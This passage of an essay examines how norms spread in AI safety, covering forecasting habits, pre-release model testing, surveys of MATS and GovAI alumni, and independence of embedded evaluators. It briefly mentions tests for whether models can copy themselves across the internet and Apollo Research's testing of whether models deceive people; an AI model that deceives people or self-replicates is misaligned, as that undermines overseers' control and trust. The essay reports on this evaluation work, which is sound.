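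Other fields had faced the problem of how to handle dangerous findings. In 2011 and 2012, biologists argued over whether to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Computer security researchers had long given companies time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Secrecy also protects a laboratory's commercial lead, so caution about publishing is weak evidence that the norm came from FHI, unless the laboratory withholds something it would have profited from releasing.

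### Numerical forecasts

Researchers in this network often express beliefs about AI as probabilities. FHI began surveying AI experts about future progress in 2011, and the surveys found little agreement. Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering the practice. GovAI continues the habit: in a 2025 study, its researcher Luca Righetti estimated that AI with certain abilities could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equated this to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000/0.0085).

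Stating a belief as a number makes it easier to check, but also easier to quote out of context. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano a "doomer" in its headline because he had once put the chance of AI ending in disaster at 50%.

GovAI probably inherited this norm from FHI, since members of the same team continued the same kind of work. The norm's wider spread had several sources. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, was an early advocate of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Jason Matheny, an FHI alumnus, began forecasting tournaments in American intelligence research, which is good evidence that an alumnus took the norm into government. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been measuring the accuracy of experts' forecasts since the 1980s, long before FHI existed. He later co-wrote a report on existential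 risk that appears in FHI's *Archived Papers*, so in this case outside research influenced FHI.

### Testing before release

Government testing of AI models for dangerous abilities is the clearest case of alumni carrying a norm into new organizations. ARC Evals tested models before release, then became one of the British taskforce's first partners. Irving, a former colleague of ARC Evals' co-founder, became a research director at the taskforce. Christiano advised the British team before running tests for the American team. The two countries' institutes thus hired or worked with people who had helped develop the method. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before their release, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act with little supervision.

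Even here, the idea has older sources. Drug companies have to test medicines before selling them, and engineers check aircraft software before anyone flies with it. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, specialized in software for systems where failure can kill people. Her security firm, Trail of Bits, was another of the taskforce's first partners. Governments would probably have tested AI models eventually without anyone from OpenAI, but they might have started later and looked for different dangers. Drug regulators and aircraft engineers would not have thought to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

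### What alumni surveys can show

Training programmes publish more about their alumni than most employers do. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) surveyed people from the first four MATS programmes, and a 2025 MATS survey covered more cohorts. Christopher Clay collected the online profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

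| Source | People covered | Share still in the field | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilistrutil | 72 MATS alumni | 78% in alignment work | 54% did not respond |
| MATS | 123 MATS alumni | "50–80%+" by its own summary | Volunteers, with no response rate |
| Clay | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | Roughly 80% | Only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn |
| GovAI | GovAI fellows a year after finishing | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles | Number of people not given |

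These figures probably overstate how many alumni stay, because people who leave have less reason to answer a survey from their old programme or to mention it on LinkedIn. In the 2024 survey, 46% of alumni responded and 78% of those worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% (0.78 × 0.46) if every non-respondent had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. GovAI's 60% is not directly comparable, because it leaves out people who moved into other kinds of AI safety work, temporary jobs or further study.

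The 2025 MATS survey also reports its results inconsistently. Its detailed results put about 95% of 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and about 81% at frontier laboratories. Both figures can be right only if the analysis counted most respondents in both groups, and neither matches the survey's own summary. The older survey found only one of 72 respondents working on making AI more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni in his data, about 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories outside their safety teams. He acknowledged that his classification was quick and subjective.

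Some alumni have founded organizations. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, several respondents mentioned starting research groups, and one answer was about Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow, and Apollo became a partner of the British taskforce in October 2023. Longterm Wiki puts the share of MATS alumni who founded organizations at 10%, but does not define who counts as a founder, so the figure could include both two-person groups with a grant and evaluators with access to unreleased models.

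In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni mentioned gaining better research or technical skills from MATS, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits can advance a career without changing how a person thinks. The survey had no question about whether fellows had adopted their mentors' views on secrecy, risk or working at a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about norms.

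### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

None of these sources compares alumni with rejected applicants. This matters because the programmes are extremely selective, and the people they admit might have stayed in AI safety without them. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme and made roughly 120 offers.

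Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has argued that a realistic alternative to the program for its fellows is to seek a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope to find a mentor. He noted that many rejected applicants were already very capable. If a large share of those applicants also ended up in AI safety, MATS's retention figures would look much less impressive, even if MATS had made its fellows better researchers.

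MATS already has much of the data for a comparison like the one at Teach For America. In 2026 it gave applicants for empirical research a combined score, and about 600 people advanced to the final stage. A comparison at that cutoff would show little, because applicants who only just advanced almost never received an offer. Comparing the last people who got offers with the 63 on the waiting list would be more useful. In earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so applicants near that boundary were probably alike in ability.

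But one cohort would be too small. If half of each group would otherwise stay in AI safety, comparing 63 people from the waiting list with 63 who got offers would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Four such cohorts would reduce it to about 9. The researchers would also have to track people who reapplied, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 26% of applicants had applied before. Others join a different programme. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had done at least one other fellowship, which makes it hard to credit any single one with their careers or beliefs.

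### The argument for shaping a young field

Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a major moral priority, have a particular reason to care about a field's first staff. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", in which institutions and ideas are easy to change when new and much harder later. For example, Americans had amended the US Constitution eleven times by 1795 but have amended it only sixteen times since.

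Applied to AI safety, the argument is that a few hundred people can set standards of good practice that thousands of later arrivals will take for granted. If advanced AI affects every later generation, a slightly better norm set early could do an enormous amount of good. On this view, training a few people now may be worth more than training many in ten years.

The argument depends heavily on newcomers copying the people already there. Suppose that 100 early staff all hold a norm that 20% of outsiders share, and the field doubles three times without anyone leaving. Let w be the weight that newcomers give to their colleagues' behaviour, with the rest of their behaviour coming from outside. At each doubling, the field's excess over 20% is multiplied by

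(1 + w)/2

About 54% of the field will hold the norm at the end if w is 0.5, but only about 33% will if w is 0.1, which is close to what recruits in Dallas took from a single trainer. Programmes that select people who already agree with the norm would raise both figures, but then the norm would last because of selection.

The early staff must also gain authority and stay long enough to use it. Leung and Irving did so in Britain. In the United States, the Commerce Department replaced the AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST, the agency that houses it. Both happened within two years of the institutes' creation. Even if the first staff of a new government body can easily shape it, the next minister can change it just as easily.

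Finally, the early norms have to be good, because norms that are hard to change also preserve mistakes. The first staff of AI safety organizations disagree about whether anyone should be building more capable models. If the field settles early on the wrong answer, a training programme that passes on norms effectively will make things worse.

### Trust, blind spots and former colleagues

A shared background has advantages. People who have worked together can start quickly, and they already agree on what terms such as "corrigibility" mean. Trust also helps an evaluator gain access to confidential models. In June 2023, a British institute that refused to hire from AI laboratories or safety groups would have had almost nobody who could run its tests.

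A private vocabulary can isolate a group. Sandberg admits that FHI made serious missteps in dealing with the rest of the university because it misjudged how others would receive its messages. People with the same training may also overlook the same dangers. Phillips similarly compared the copying of habits between law firms to inbreeding. Shared donors can add to the problem, since researchers have a reason to choose subjects their funders consider important.

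Researchers at FHI disagreed about some basic questions. In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher there, argued against the common assumption that very capable AI would consist of agents with their own goals, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services. But he and his colleagues all thought that advanced AI deserved years of study, and people who rejected that premise were less likely to apply.

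Evaluators may find it harder to be impartial when they assess former colleagues. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a "neutral third party" to test models so that companies would not be judging their own work. Barnes and Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders, and their evaluation group had helped Anthropic with its safety framework. Friendship might make evaluators lenient, although a bad parting could make them harsher. Evaluators may also miss flaws in a framework they helped design.

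Agreements announced in 2026 made these ties more important. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

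The comparison with bank examiners is useful but incomplete, because a regulator with legal powers chooses the examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Regulators also commonly move examiners after a few years to keep them from growing too close to one bank. Embedded evaluators will work beside laboratory staff every day and may pick up their assumptions, even if they had no earlier connection to the laboratory. The financial advisers who gained new colleagues through mergers show that this can happen in mid-career.

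OpenAI's use of four evaluators gives some protection, because they are less likely to all miss the same problems. But they have ties within the field. Transluce's co-founder Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Christiano, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. A good check would be to give the same model to a METR team and to a qualified team with no ties to either company, then compare the number and seriousness of the problems they report. Comparing METR's findings at Anthropic with its findings at OpenAI would be less informative, because METR's founder has former colleagues at both.

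Future jobs may influence evaluators as much as past ones. Rajkumar, the British department's first frontier AI researcher, later joined Anthropic to work on international policy, and GovAI lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its alumni's destinations. An evaluator who hopes to join a laboratory has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without any friends there. Government rules covered conflicts of interest among the British taskforce's staff and the jobs they took after leaving. Private evaluators could adopt similar rules, including a waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have tested, but this would make it harder to recruit from an already small pool.
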